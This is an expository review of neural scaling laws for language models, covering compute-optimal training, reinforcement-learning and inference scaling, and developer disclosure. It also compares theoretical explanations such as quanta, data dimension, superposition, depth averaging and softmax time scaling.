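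Arithmetic with fewer bits takes less compute, so a developer can train a larger model, or train for longer, on the same compute budget. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation takes is proportional to the number of bits. Under that assumption, they found that the best training precision is about 7 to 8 bits at any compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the best precision rises with compute, but stays between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets.

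Kumar and colleagues found that compressing a model after training increases its loss more when the model has had more training tokens per parameter. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 268 experiments on models trained with low-precision parameters. The error from low precision fell as models grew and rose with the number of training tokens. A small model trained on many tokens may therefore be harder to compress than a larger model with the same loss.

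### Training small models past the optimum

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter ignores the cost of running the finished model. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, add this cost to that of training. For a dense model that processes Q tokens in use, the total is about

6ND + 2NQ

Suppose a smaller model with more training tokens reaches the same loss as a larger one. If the two models have N₁ and N₂ parameters and D₁ and D₂ training tokens, with N₁ the smaller, their total costs are equal when

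Q = 3 × (N₁D₁ − N₂D₂)/(N₂ − N₁)

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives the number of tokens that smaller models would need to match Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 nats. The last column adds the compute for processing 10 trillion tokens once the model is in use.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, in FLOP | Training plus use, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
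| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

Halving the number of parameters raises the training compute by 30%. The smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations per token once in use, so it recovers the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again multiplies the training compute by four, and the model needs far more use to recover the extra compute. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it trained on. The third row is only a rough guide, because the formula was fitted to runs with at most 341 tokens per parameter.

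Some developers have gone further than this. Zhao and Ren give the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. According to the refitted formula, a model of about 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. However, it would take about four times as much compute per token to run. The best size therefore depends on how many tokens the model will process, which is hard to forecast. Small models also use less memory and respond faster, and the formula doesn't include either factor.

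### Reinforcement learning

Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Mistral continued this training for three weeks after it released the preview of Large 4, without changing the model's architecture or size. According to Lautier, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%.

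Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how success rates change with this kind of compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the success rate on problems held out from training, R₀ is the rate at the start, M is the highest rate the run can approach and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

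Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems at the start, its limit is 60% and B is 1. At C_mid, it solves 40%. With ten times as much compute it solves 56%, and with a hundred times as much, 59.6%. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

A power law has the same exponent throughout, but Khatri and colleagues' curve starts almost flat because a little training barely changes the success rate. Far beyond C_mid, the gap between the success rate and its limit M shrinks roughly as a power law with exponent B. M depends on the model and the training method, whereas the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula is meant to describe the text.

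The distinction between M and B matters when developers choose a training method. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes raised the limit, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. Calculating the final layer's output at 32-bit precision, for example, raised the fitted limit from 52% to 61%. A method that does better early on can have a lower limit, so a short comparison can favour the wrong method.

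Khatri and colleagues also used the curve to forecast a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half, and the result was close to the forecast. Developers extrapolate pretraining loss much further than this. Most of the experiments used mathematics problems, and the success rate depends on how hard the problems are, so the fitted constants don't apply to other tasks.

### Compute spent while answering

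A developer can also improve a model's results without changing its parameters by letting it generate more text for each answer or make several attempts. Mistral Large 4, for example, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. An answer ten times as long uses about ten times as much compute.

For repeated attempts, Zhao and Ren give a simple formula. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

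1 − (1 − p)^k

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such a curve in *Large Language Monkeys*. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Lite test with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling of attempts. In several of their tests, the share of problems solved rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

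The measured improvement was much slower than the formula gives for equally difficult problems. If p were 0.159 for every fault, five attempts would solve 58% of them. The improvement was probably slower because some faults are easy for the model and others almost impossible, and extra attempts help little with either. Zhao and Ren make the same point with an extreme case in which half the problems have p = 1 and half have p = 0, so the average success rate is 50% with any number of attempts.

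A fault also counts as solved on the curve if any attempt succeeds, which is useful only if someone can identify the successful attempt. Programmers can often do this by running tests. Where no automatic check existed, Brown and colleagues found that results from choosing answers by majority vote or with a scoring model stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

### Less training compute, better models

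Training compute has therefore become a poor way to rank models. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either figure, so Epoch AI relied on indirect evidence. It explained the drop by arguing that OpenAI could improve its models more, for the same compute, by doing more post-training on a smaller model than by pretraining a larger one. This is consistent with the pretraining laws, which predict loss for models trained in the same way.

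Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Over five years, halving every five months gives a 4,000-fold improvement, while halving every 14 months gives about 20-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the improvement from test scores instead and reported higher rates, though it described them as broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

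A method's benefit can depend on the scale at which developers use it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). A 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their small experiments on individual improvements, together with results from the literature, accounted for less than 100-fold. They also compared transformers with an older type of network at several scales. Loss fell with a steeper exponent for transformers, so the advantage of transformers grew with compute. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. That figure applies to the largest models, and a developer training a small one would have gained much less.

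### What developers no longer disclose

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens, and Google did the same for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish the total or active parameters, training tokens or training compute of their leading closed models. They also don't say how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can measure how well these models perform and how much text they generate per answer, but can only estimate N, D and C.

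Releasing a model's weights makes its parameter count and architecture public, but not how it was trained. For Mistral Large 3, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code or information on the pretraining data. Mistral has said it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, but calculating the compute also requires the training time and efficiency.

These omissions can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and providers of such models have extra obligations. With 52 billion active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would pass that threshold after about 32 trillion training tokens. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't show how the model is classified.

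## Explanations that find the power law in the data

A good explanation of the scaling laws would predict the values of the exponents as well as the power-law shape, preferably before anyone fits the loss curve. Predicting only the shape is weak evidence for an explanation. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) point out in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that similar curves can result from too few observations, a model that can't represent enough, or incomplete training.

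Several explanations start from power laws in the text itself. The best known of these is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to k^(−z). According to *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), z is close to 1 in a wide range of languages. If z is exactly 1, the thousandth most common word appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. The training data therefore contains a few patterns that appear very often and many that appear very rarely.

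### Rare patterns

In 2021, Hutter showed that if the frequencies of items in the data follow a power law, the error of a learner that only memorizes what it has seen also falls as a power law as the data grows. Michaud and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2023. In their account, a network learns discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, starting with those needed most often, and the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops.

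The exponents follow from a short calculation. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on each token that needs it. A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need the others. Adding up their shares gives

excess loss ∝ n^(−a)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^(−a).

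For data, suppose the network has to meet a skill some fixed number of times before it learns it. In D tokens, skill k comes up about D × k^(−(a+1)) times, apart from a constant. The rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which this equals the required number, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)). Substituting this into the formula above gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−a/(a+1))

With a = 0.34, for example, using ten times as many parameters reduces the excess loss to 46% of its original value, while using ten times as much text reduces it to 56%. More text helps less because much of it covers skills the network already has.

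Zhao and Ren derive the data exponent without assuming a sharp cut-off between learned and unlearned patterns. If a pattern has probability q, the chance that it is still unseen after D independent draws is about e^(−Dq). Using this probability instead of a sharp cut-off changes the constant in the power law but not the exponent. Their calculation also shows that if the number of patterns is finite, the power law eventually ends and the error falls exponentially, because there are no rarer patterns left to find.

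This account makes a testable prediction, since the exponent for parameters determines the one for data.

| Fit | Exponent for N | Predicted exponent for D | Fitted exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original constants | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

The prediction is fairly close to the original Chinchilla value, the one available in 2023, but far from the refitted value. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but it is larger in two of the three fits.

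The best split of compute between parameters and data provides a sharper test. These two exponents imply that the best number of parameters grows as C^(1/(a+2)), which is C^0.43 for a = 0.348. The refitted formula gives C^0.51 with a standard error of 0.018, so the predicted exponent is too low by almost five standard errors. The tuned experiments of Porian and colleagues, which don't depend on the Chinchilla runs, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.52.

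A looser version of the theory can fit these results. Zhao and Ren let a pattern's frequency fall as k^(−f) and its contribution to the loss fall as k^(−w), which gives a data exponent of (w − 1)/f. In the quanta calculation, w and f both equal a + 1. If a network still learns the patterns in order, the parameter exponent is w − 1, and dividing it by the data exponent gives f. The refitted constants give an f of 0.95. This is too low for an endless list of patterns, whose frequencies can add up to 1 only if f is greater than 1, but a value just above 1 would be within the uncertainty of the fit. However, this version fits better because it has an additional adjustable constant, and nobody can measure f and w in a text without first knowing what the patterns are.

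If the theory is right, the relevant patterns can't be single words and must be something else, such as combinations of words, facts or grammatical rules. Hutter's exponent for data is 1 − 1/z, which equals a/(a+1) when z = a + 1, and it is positive only if z is greater than 1. Enoch and Dohmatob measured z as 0.935 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 0.944 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. When z is below 1, the result depends on the size of the vocabulary. Enoch and Dohmatob analysed a simple model that predicts each token from only the previous one and represents each token by a list of random numbers. When z is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, longer lists remove almost none of the avoidable error until their length is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary size.

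### The losses of single tokens

The mechanism works in artificial problems. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on many separate tasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular handful of bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others, and the drop in total loss could be broken down into the learning of one task after another. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists later proofs for this problem and two others.

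In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in language models. They did over 110 training runs, using models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data. At many points in each run, they recorded the loss on every token in a fixed test text, counting each occurrence of a word as a separate token. The average loss followed a power law, but a typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and then stayed low. A given token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starts.

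Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. If the number of tokens learned at time t is proportional to t^(−(1+s)), then the number still to be learned is proportional to t^(−s), so the average loss also falls as a power law. They combined the measured learning times with a single average shape for the drop in a token's loss, and closely reproduced the slope of the total loss curve. This also worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training time.

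These results are good evidence that a smooth loss curve in a full-sized training run can be made up of many separate steps. They don't predict the curve's exponent, because the learning times come from the same runs as the curve. Nobody has yet explained why the learning times follow a power law. Nor does a drop in one token's loss show that the model has acquired one skill. Learning times can still help speed up training. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts whose tokens a model was about to learn, the test loss fell 11% faster.

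### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan proposed a different explanation in 2020, based on geometry. They treated every possible input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumed that real inputs lie on a smooth surface with far fewer, just as a mountain road is a one-dimensional line even though each point on it has three coordinates. In their account, the dimension of this surface, d, determines the scaling exponent.

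Suppose a network divides the surface into K regions and approximates the right answer separately in each. A region of width h has a volume proportional to h^d, so h is proportional to K^(−1/d). Halving the width takes four times as many regions on a two-dimensional surface, but 4,096 times as many on a 12-dimensional one. If the right answer varies smoothly and the network uses a linear approximation in each region, the error is proportional to h². Close to the best possible prediction, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, or h⁴. If K is proportional to the number of parameters, then

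excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Zhao and Ren derive upper limits on the error in the general case. For a target with smoothness s, the limit on the error falls as K^(−s/d), and the limit on the squared error falls as K^(−2s/d). The exponent is also doubled in the limit on the loss used for language models, as long as the model never assigns a probability too close to zero.

Researchers can invert the formula to calculate the dimension from a fitted exponent. The result depends on the fit and on the assumptions about smoothness.

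| Assumptions | Exponent | Dimension if the exponent is 0.076 | Dimension if the exponent is 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation (s = 2), squared error | 4/d | 53 | 12 |
| Constant approximation (s = 1), squared error | 2/d | 26 | 6 |
| Constant approximation (s = 1), loss proportional to the error | 1/d | 13 | 3 |

Kaplan and colleagues found the exponent of 0.076 and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34, both by training transformers mainly on English text. The two collections of text are unlikely to have dimensions as different as 53 and 12. The exponents differ largely because Kaplan's fit had no offset and left out the vocabulary table, so a dimension calculated this way reflects how the researchers fitted the curve at least as much as it reflects the text.

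Testing this explanation requires measuring the dimension d separately. Sharma and Kaplan could do this in small experiments, where they trained one network to imitate another and controlled the dimension of the problem. For a large language model, even an exact value of d would not be enough to predict the exponent, because a deep network can use the same parameters in many regions. Zhao and Ren allow for this by letting the number of regions grow as some power of N. The exponent is then multiplied by that power, which nobody knows for a transformer. It is also unclear whether text forms a smooth surface, since adding the word "not" can completely change how a sentence continues.

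The geometric account predicts the relation between the two exponents better than the quanta hypothesis does. D training examples spread over the surface lie about D^(−1/d) apart, so the argument used for parameters gives the same exponent for data. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime and distinguish it from a variance-limited one, in which the error comes from random variation. Equal exponents are compatible with the refitted values of 0.348 and 0.366, but linear models can also produce them without assuming a surface.

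### Linear models and the spectrum of the data

In a linear model, a fixed rule computes a list of numbers, called features, from each input, and training adjusts only the weight given to each feature. The model is simple enough that researchers can calculate its loss exactly. The calculation depends mainly on the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are independent directions of variation, and its eigenvalues measure the variation along them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order.

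Suppose the kth eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−(1+a)) and the right answer depends on every direction in proportion to its variation. A model with N features can represent roughly the N strongest directions. The variation in the remaining directions adds up to about N^(−a), which is the error the model can't remove. Similarly, D examples are enough to estimate the weights along about D directions, which leaves an error of about D^(−a). If the right answer depends mainly on the strongest directions, the loss falls faster. Kernel models, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, behave similarly.

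Maloney and colleagues solved a model of this kind in 2022 for any combination of N and D. They found that the power law stops holding when the spectrum ends, just as the pattern-counting law does when the patterns run out. In 2024, Bordelon and colleagues published a version that describes how the loss changes during training. The same year, Paquette and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget in their model, and found that the answer falls into several distinct phases.

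These models are closely related to the geometric account. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of independent wave patterns up to a given frequency grows as that frequency to the power d. Zhao and Ren show that, for a common type of smooth data, this makes the kth eigenvalue fall as a power of k, with an exponent inversely proportional to d. The eigenvalues therefore fall faster when the surface has fewer dimensions, and so does the loss.

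Linear models are the most rigorous of these theories but the least like a language model. They derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the spectrum, but the spectrum depends on features that the researcher must supply. A transformer learns its features during training, including ones for grammar and meaning, so there is no fixed spectrum to measure beforehand. Cagnetta and colleagues consider theories with fixed features of limited use for this reason, and cite experiments in which kernel methods and shallow networks couldn't efficiently learn even simple artificial grammars.

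### Patterns and geometry in one model

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tried to derive both discrete skills and a smooth surface from one model based on percolation theory, which studies what happens when neighbouring points are connected at random. With few connections, the points form small, separate clusters. At a critical density of connections, clusters of all sizes form, and their sizes follow a power law. Above that density, one huge cluster contains a large share of the points.

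In Brill's model the points are data and the clusters are groups of related data. Near the critical density, the network learns each cluster as a separate task, and the sizes of the tasks follow a power law, so the model resembles the quanta hypothesis. When one cluster dominates, the network has to approximate a function on a single large surface, and the exponent depends on the surface's dimension. In this model, the two older theories describe different kinds of data, so they are compatible. Brill tested the model on data from percolation simulations, so the test doesn't show which regime natural text belongs to, if either.

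### Exponents from the statistics of language

Patterns, surfaces and spectra are hard to measure in a text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used two measurable statistics to calculate the exponent for data.

One of these is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor who knows the n tokens before it. Claude Shannon estimated this for English in 1951 by asking people to guess. In 1990, Hilberg reanalysed his data and proposed a power law, a history that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

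H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−g)

where H_∞ is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context. They write γ for the exponent g.

The other statistic is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers measured how much more or less often the second appears n places after the first than it would by chance. They put the results in a matrix and used its largest singular value as the strength of the strongest relation. They assume that this value falls as n^(−c), where c is the exponent they call β.

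These counts contain random error. In a sample of D tokens, the error is proportional to 1/√D, so a relation is detectable only if n^(−c) is larger than that, apart from a constant. The greatest distance at which a network could learn to use earlier tokens, called the horizon, therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the network makes good use of everything within the horizon and no use of anything beyond it, its loss is about equal to H_n at the horizon, and

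excess loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

With c = 0.88, ten times as much text lengthens the horizon by a factor of 3.7.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained a separate model for each amount of text and made sure model size didn't limit the result.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
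|---|---|---|
| Context exponent, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for D | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, five smallest amounts of text | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all the amounts they list | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 amounts) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 amounts) |

This is the closest any of these theories has come to predicting an exponent for real text. The prediction agrees well with measurements on small amounts of text, but on TinyStories the measured exponent declines as the fit includes more text, until the predicted and measured ranges barely overlap. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a decline once the horizon approaches the longest context the model can process.

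They also examined the loss at each context length separately. If the theory is right, the amount of text needed to use n earlier tokens grows as n^(2c), and the loss a model can then reach falls as n^(−g). Dividing the amount of text by the first factor and the loss by the second should make the curves for all context lengths coincide. The curves did coincide for most models, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers changed the exponents. The researchers did not explain the exception, a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with c at about 0.65 instead of 0.88.

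The prediction depends on trained models more than the formula suggests. Nobody can count every possible context of 16 tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of their best-trained transformers. Several other types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. But for WikiText, the central estimate is based on only three context lengths, and the correlations in that dataset follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that.

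The theory concerns the excess loss over H_∞, but the researchers fitted power laws to the whole loss, both for g and for the measured exponent. The two can still be compared fairly, because any curve for H_n would give a loss curve with 1/(2c) times its slope. However, both slopes would flatten as the loss approached H_∞, so the experiments support a growing horizon better than they support a constant exponent. The values of 0.14 and 0.19 also can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 0.37, which describes only the excess loss.

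H_n may not follow a power law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theoretical curve with measurements of how prediction improves with context. Most of the fits were excellent, but for the Qwen and Llama models the loss at first appeared to fall faster than a power law.

The tests were also limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't claim that the same mechanism dominates at that scale. The theory gives no exponent for parameters or compute.

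Even the data exponent depends partly on the network. The formula holds only if a network learns to use the tokens within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. The transformers in the experiments did, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to be too slow, which would give them a smaller exponent on the same text. A better network might have a larger exponent. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, learned from less data than should be possible under the theory.

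## Explanations that find the power law in the network and its training

Most of the explanations in the previous section start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether one is necessary by training transformers on data that had none. They connected 8,192 nodes with 53,292 randomly placed links, which gives each node 13 neighbours on average, with little variation. A random walk on this graph moves repeatedly from one node to a neighbour, choosing each neighbour with equal probability. Each node is a token, so a walk is a text in which the next token depends only on the current one. The frequencies of tokens and token pairs don't follow a power law, and the relation between two steps weakens exponentially with the distance between them.

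Two-layer transformers still had power-law losses on these walks. The loss fell with an average exponent of 1.03 in the number of parameters, N, when the amount of data was fixed, and 0.75 in the number of training tokens, D, when the network was fixed. Both fits included an offset. Exponential curves with the same number of constants had about seven times the squared error for N and 24 times for D.

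This shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. Power laws in text may still affect language models, since the same kind of curve can have different causes in different systems.

A power law in D is also less surprising here than it may seem, because a program could learn the walks just by counting how often each node follows each other node, and its loss would follow a power law too. The random error in those frequencies is proportional to 1/√D, and the excess loss depends on the square of the error, so it would fall as 1/D, an exponent of 1, whatever the probabilities were. The transformers' loss fell more slowly than that, and counting doesn't explain why it depends on N as it does.

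The exponents also vary with the graph. For a graph with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, they were 0.67 for N and 0.68 for D. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the results depended on a careful search for good training settings. They suggest that training each network size with the best possible method might remove the power law in N, because small networks may be able to represent a good solution but fail to learn it.

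### From random walks to language

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers, with the same settings, on each of four texts that were progressively more like language. The simplest came from a table of about 33 million token pairs, showing which tokens follow which in FineWeb-Edu, the filtered web collection. For the second and third, they trained transformers with one and two layers on FineWeb-Edu and sampled text from them. The fourth was FineWeb-Edu itself.

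| Training text | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for N fell by almost half, mostly between the first text and the second. Barkeshli and colleagues describe the exponent for D as relatively stable at about 0.5. It declined slightly, but the fits at different network sizes also varied by 0.05 to 0.09.

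The data therefore affects how much a larger network helps, even though the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. An explanation based only on the network would have to account for this effect of the data.

### Superposition

Several such explanations start from m, the width of the network's token vectors. A network represents a feature, meaning a pattern in the data, as a direction in the space of these vectors. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than m features must let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

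Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Three arrows of length 1 in a plane are furthest apart at angles of 120 degrees. The overlap of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, here −0.5, and its square is 0.25. In three dimensions, six arrows can have a squared overlap of only 0.2 for every pair. For v arrows in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than

(v − m)/(m × (v − 1))

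When v is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. For 50,000 features and a width of 1,000, it is 0.00098.

Arrows pointing in random directions give the same result on average. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of an arrow's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m. A second arrow can serve as one of the axes, so the squared overlap between two arrows also averages 1/m.

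Overlap causes errors because a feature that is present also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, and doubling the width halves both.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. They controlled superposition with weight decay. Strong decay shrank the vectors of rare features to zero, so the network stored only the most common ones, without overlap. The loss came from the missing features and followed a power law only if their frequencies did, as in the quanta hypothesis. When they reversed the decay to keep every vector near length 1, the network stored all the features. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m, whether the frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or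 linearly.

The exponent for width does depend on the data when feature frequencies are very uneven. Liu and colleagues found by experiment, but did not derive, that if the kth most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−z), the exponent is approximately the larger of 1 and 2(z − 1). The data therefore affects the exponent only when z exceeds 1.5. For tokens in text, z is close to 1.

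They also examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output layer has one vector per token in the vocabulary, and the average squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. This is weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors would give the same result. The loss is a better test, and after allowing for an offset in each family and test text, they found that the loss fell as a power of width. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1 but about two standard errors below it.

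The wider models also have more layers, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Superposition alone doesn't predict an exponent of one third for N, because the exponent also depends on how depth grows with width. If the number of layers stays fixed, N grows as m² and a loss of 1/m becomes N^(−1/2). If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, N grows as m³ and the loss becomes N^(−1/3), close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. In the Chinchilla experiments N grew as m^2.52, which gives an exponent of 0.40.

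### Averaging across layers

There are several ideas about what additional layers do. Each layer might build more abstract features from the previous layer's results. The layers might instead follow a smooth path in small steps, so that more layers follow it more accurately. Or many layers might do nearly the same job with different errors, which partly cancel.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested which idea best fits language models by measuring how far each layer turns a token's vector. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between all turned the vector by similar, much smaller angles. In deeper models these angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against the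 idea that each layer adds a new level of abstraction. Successive changes also had little relation to one another, so the layers probably don't move the vector along a smooth path.

Suppose the layers average out their errors, with each of ℓ layers making 1/ℓ of the total change and an independent error also proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. The excess loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. For a smooth path, a similar calculation gives 1/ℓ³ after full training. Experiments with small networks of 6 to 48 layers produced both exponents, depending on the function the networks had to learn. The smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, so the exponent alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

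Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 recovered Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width, depth and data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent is uncertain, but it is far from 3.

With exponents of 1 for width and depth, the lowest loss for a given N comes from making both grow in proportion, and each term then falls as N^(−1/3). This prediction barely tests the claim about depth. If the width exponent is w and the depth exponent is h, the best shape gives an exponent for N of

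1/(2/w + 1/h)

With w = 0.98, raising h from 0.9 to 1.5 raises the result only from 0.32 to 0.37, and even h = 3 gives 0.42. The match with 0.34 also isn't independent evidence, because both figures come from the Chinchilla runs.

The theory fits the earlier finding that a network's shape has little effect on its loss. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* estimates from the fitted constants that the best ratio of width to depth is about 70, and that any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5%. GPT-2's ratio of 33 is within that range.

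Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same measurements, and they don't explain why the layers come to behave alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to explain this. It contrasts Liu and colleagues' account with work by Bordelon and colleagues on a simplified form of attention, in which a power law in depth comes from a power law in the data's spectrum.

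### A one-third law for training time

The loss also falls with more training, and width and depth don't explain why. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, attribute the fall to softmax, the last step of the network, which turns a score for each token into a probability. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A token gets nearly all the probability only if its score is far above the others. The correct probabilities in language are often peaked, with only a few plausible tokens out of tens of thousands.

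Let b be the spread of the network's scores. Once b is large, most contexts have a clear winner and add little to the excess loss. What remains comes mostly from contexts where the top scores are almost tied. The share of such contexts is proportional to 1/b, so the excess loss is about c/b for some constant c. Its slope with respect to b is then −c/b². Training changes b at a rate proportional to the size of this slope:

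db/dt ∝ 1/b²

where t is training time, meaning the number of updates weighted by the learning rate. The solution is b ∝ t^(1/3), so the excess loss falls as t^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as much training, because the improvement from each update shrinks as the scores spread out.

The law holds only while b is large but still far below the spread needed for the correct probabilities. If the correct probabilities are nearly even, or the network is already close to them, the loss falls roughly exponentially instead. The calculation also assumes that the network soon gets the relative sizes of the scores right and then only increases their spread. In experiments with a single layer, the loss followed the one-third law at the best learning rate, and b grew as t^0.38, slightly faster than predicted. But some runs with weight decay followed the law even though b hardly grew, so the calculation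 doesn't cover every case.

Liu and colleagues also evaluated Pythia models at different points in training and found an exponent close to one third for the part of the loss that training reduced. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to attention, which also uses softmax. Any softmax that approaches a peaked distribution can add a one-third term to the loss.

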